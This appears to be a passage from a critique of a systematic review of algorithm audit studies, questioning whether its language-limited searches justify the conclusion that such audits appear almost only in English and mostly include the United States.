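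They defend the choice by noting that the main conferences and journals for this work, including FAccT and *Digital Journalism*, publish in English, and that their searches of Google Scholar and Scopus in six other languages found no empirical audits. They conclude that academic auditing work appears "primarily, if not exclusively" in English-language outlets.

The review is convincing that algorithm audit studies are primarily in English, but not that they are exclusively so. It didn't search in Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or Hindi. It also acknowledges that Scopus has biases, so searching Scopus is a weak test of what Scopus leaves out. A researcher writing in Mandarin may not use a phrase that translates as "algorithm audit", and most of the English studies don't have "audit" in their titles either.

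Missed studies are much less likely to overturn the conclusion that most audits examine English content than the conclusion that most include the United States. The English share would fall to half only if the search had missed 89 audits of content in other languages, which is hard to believe given how few audits the extra searches found. The United States share would fall to half if the search had missed 24 audits of other countries.
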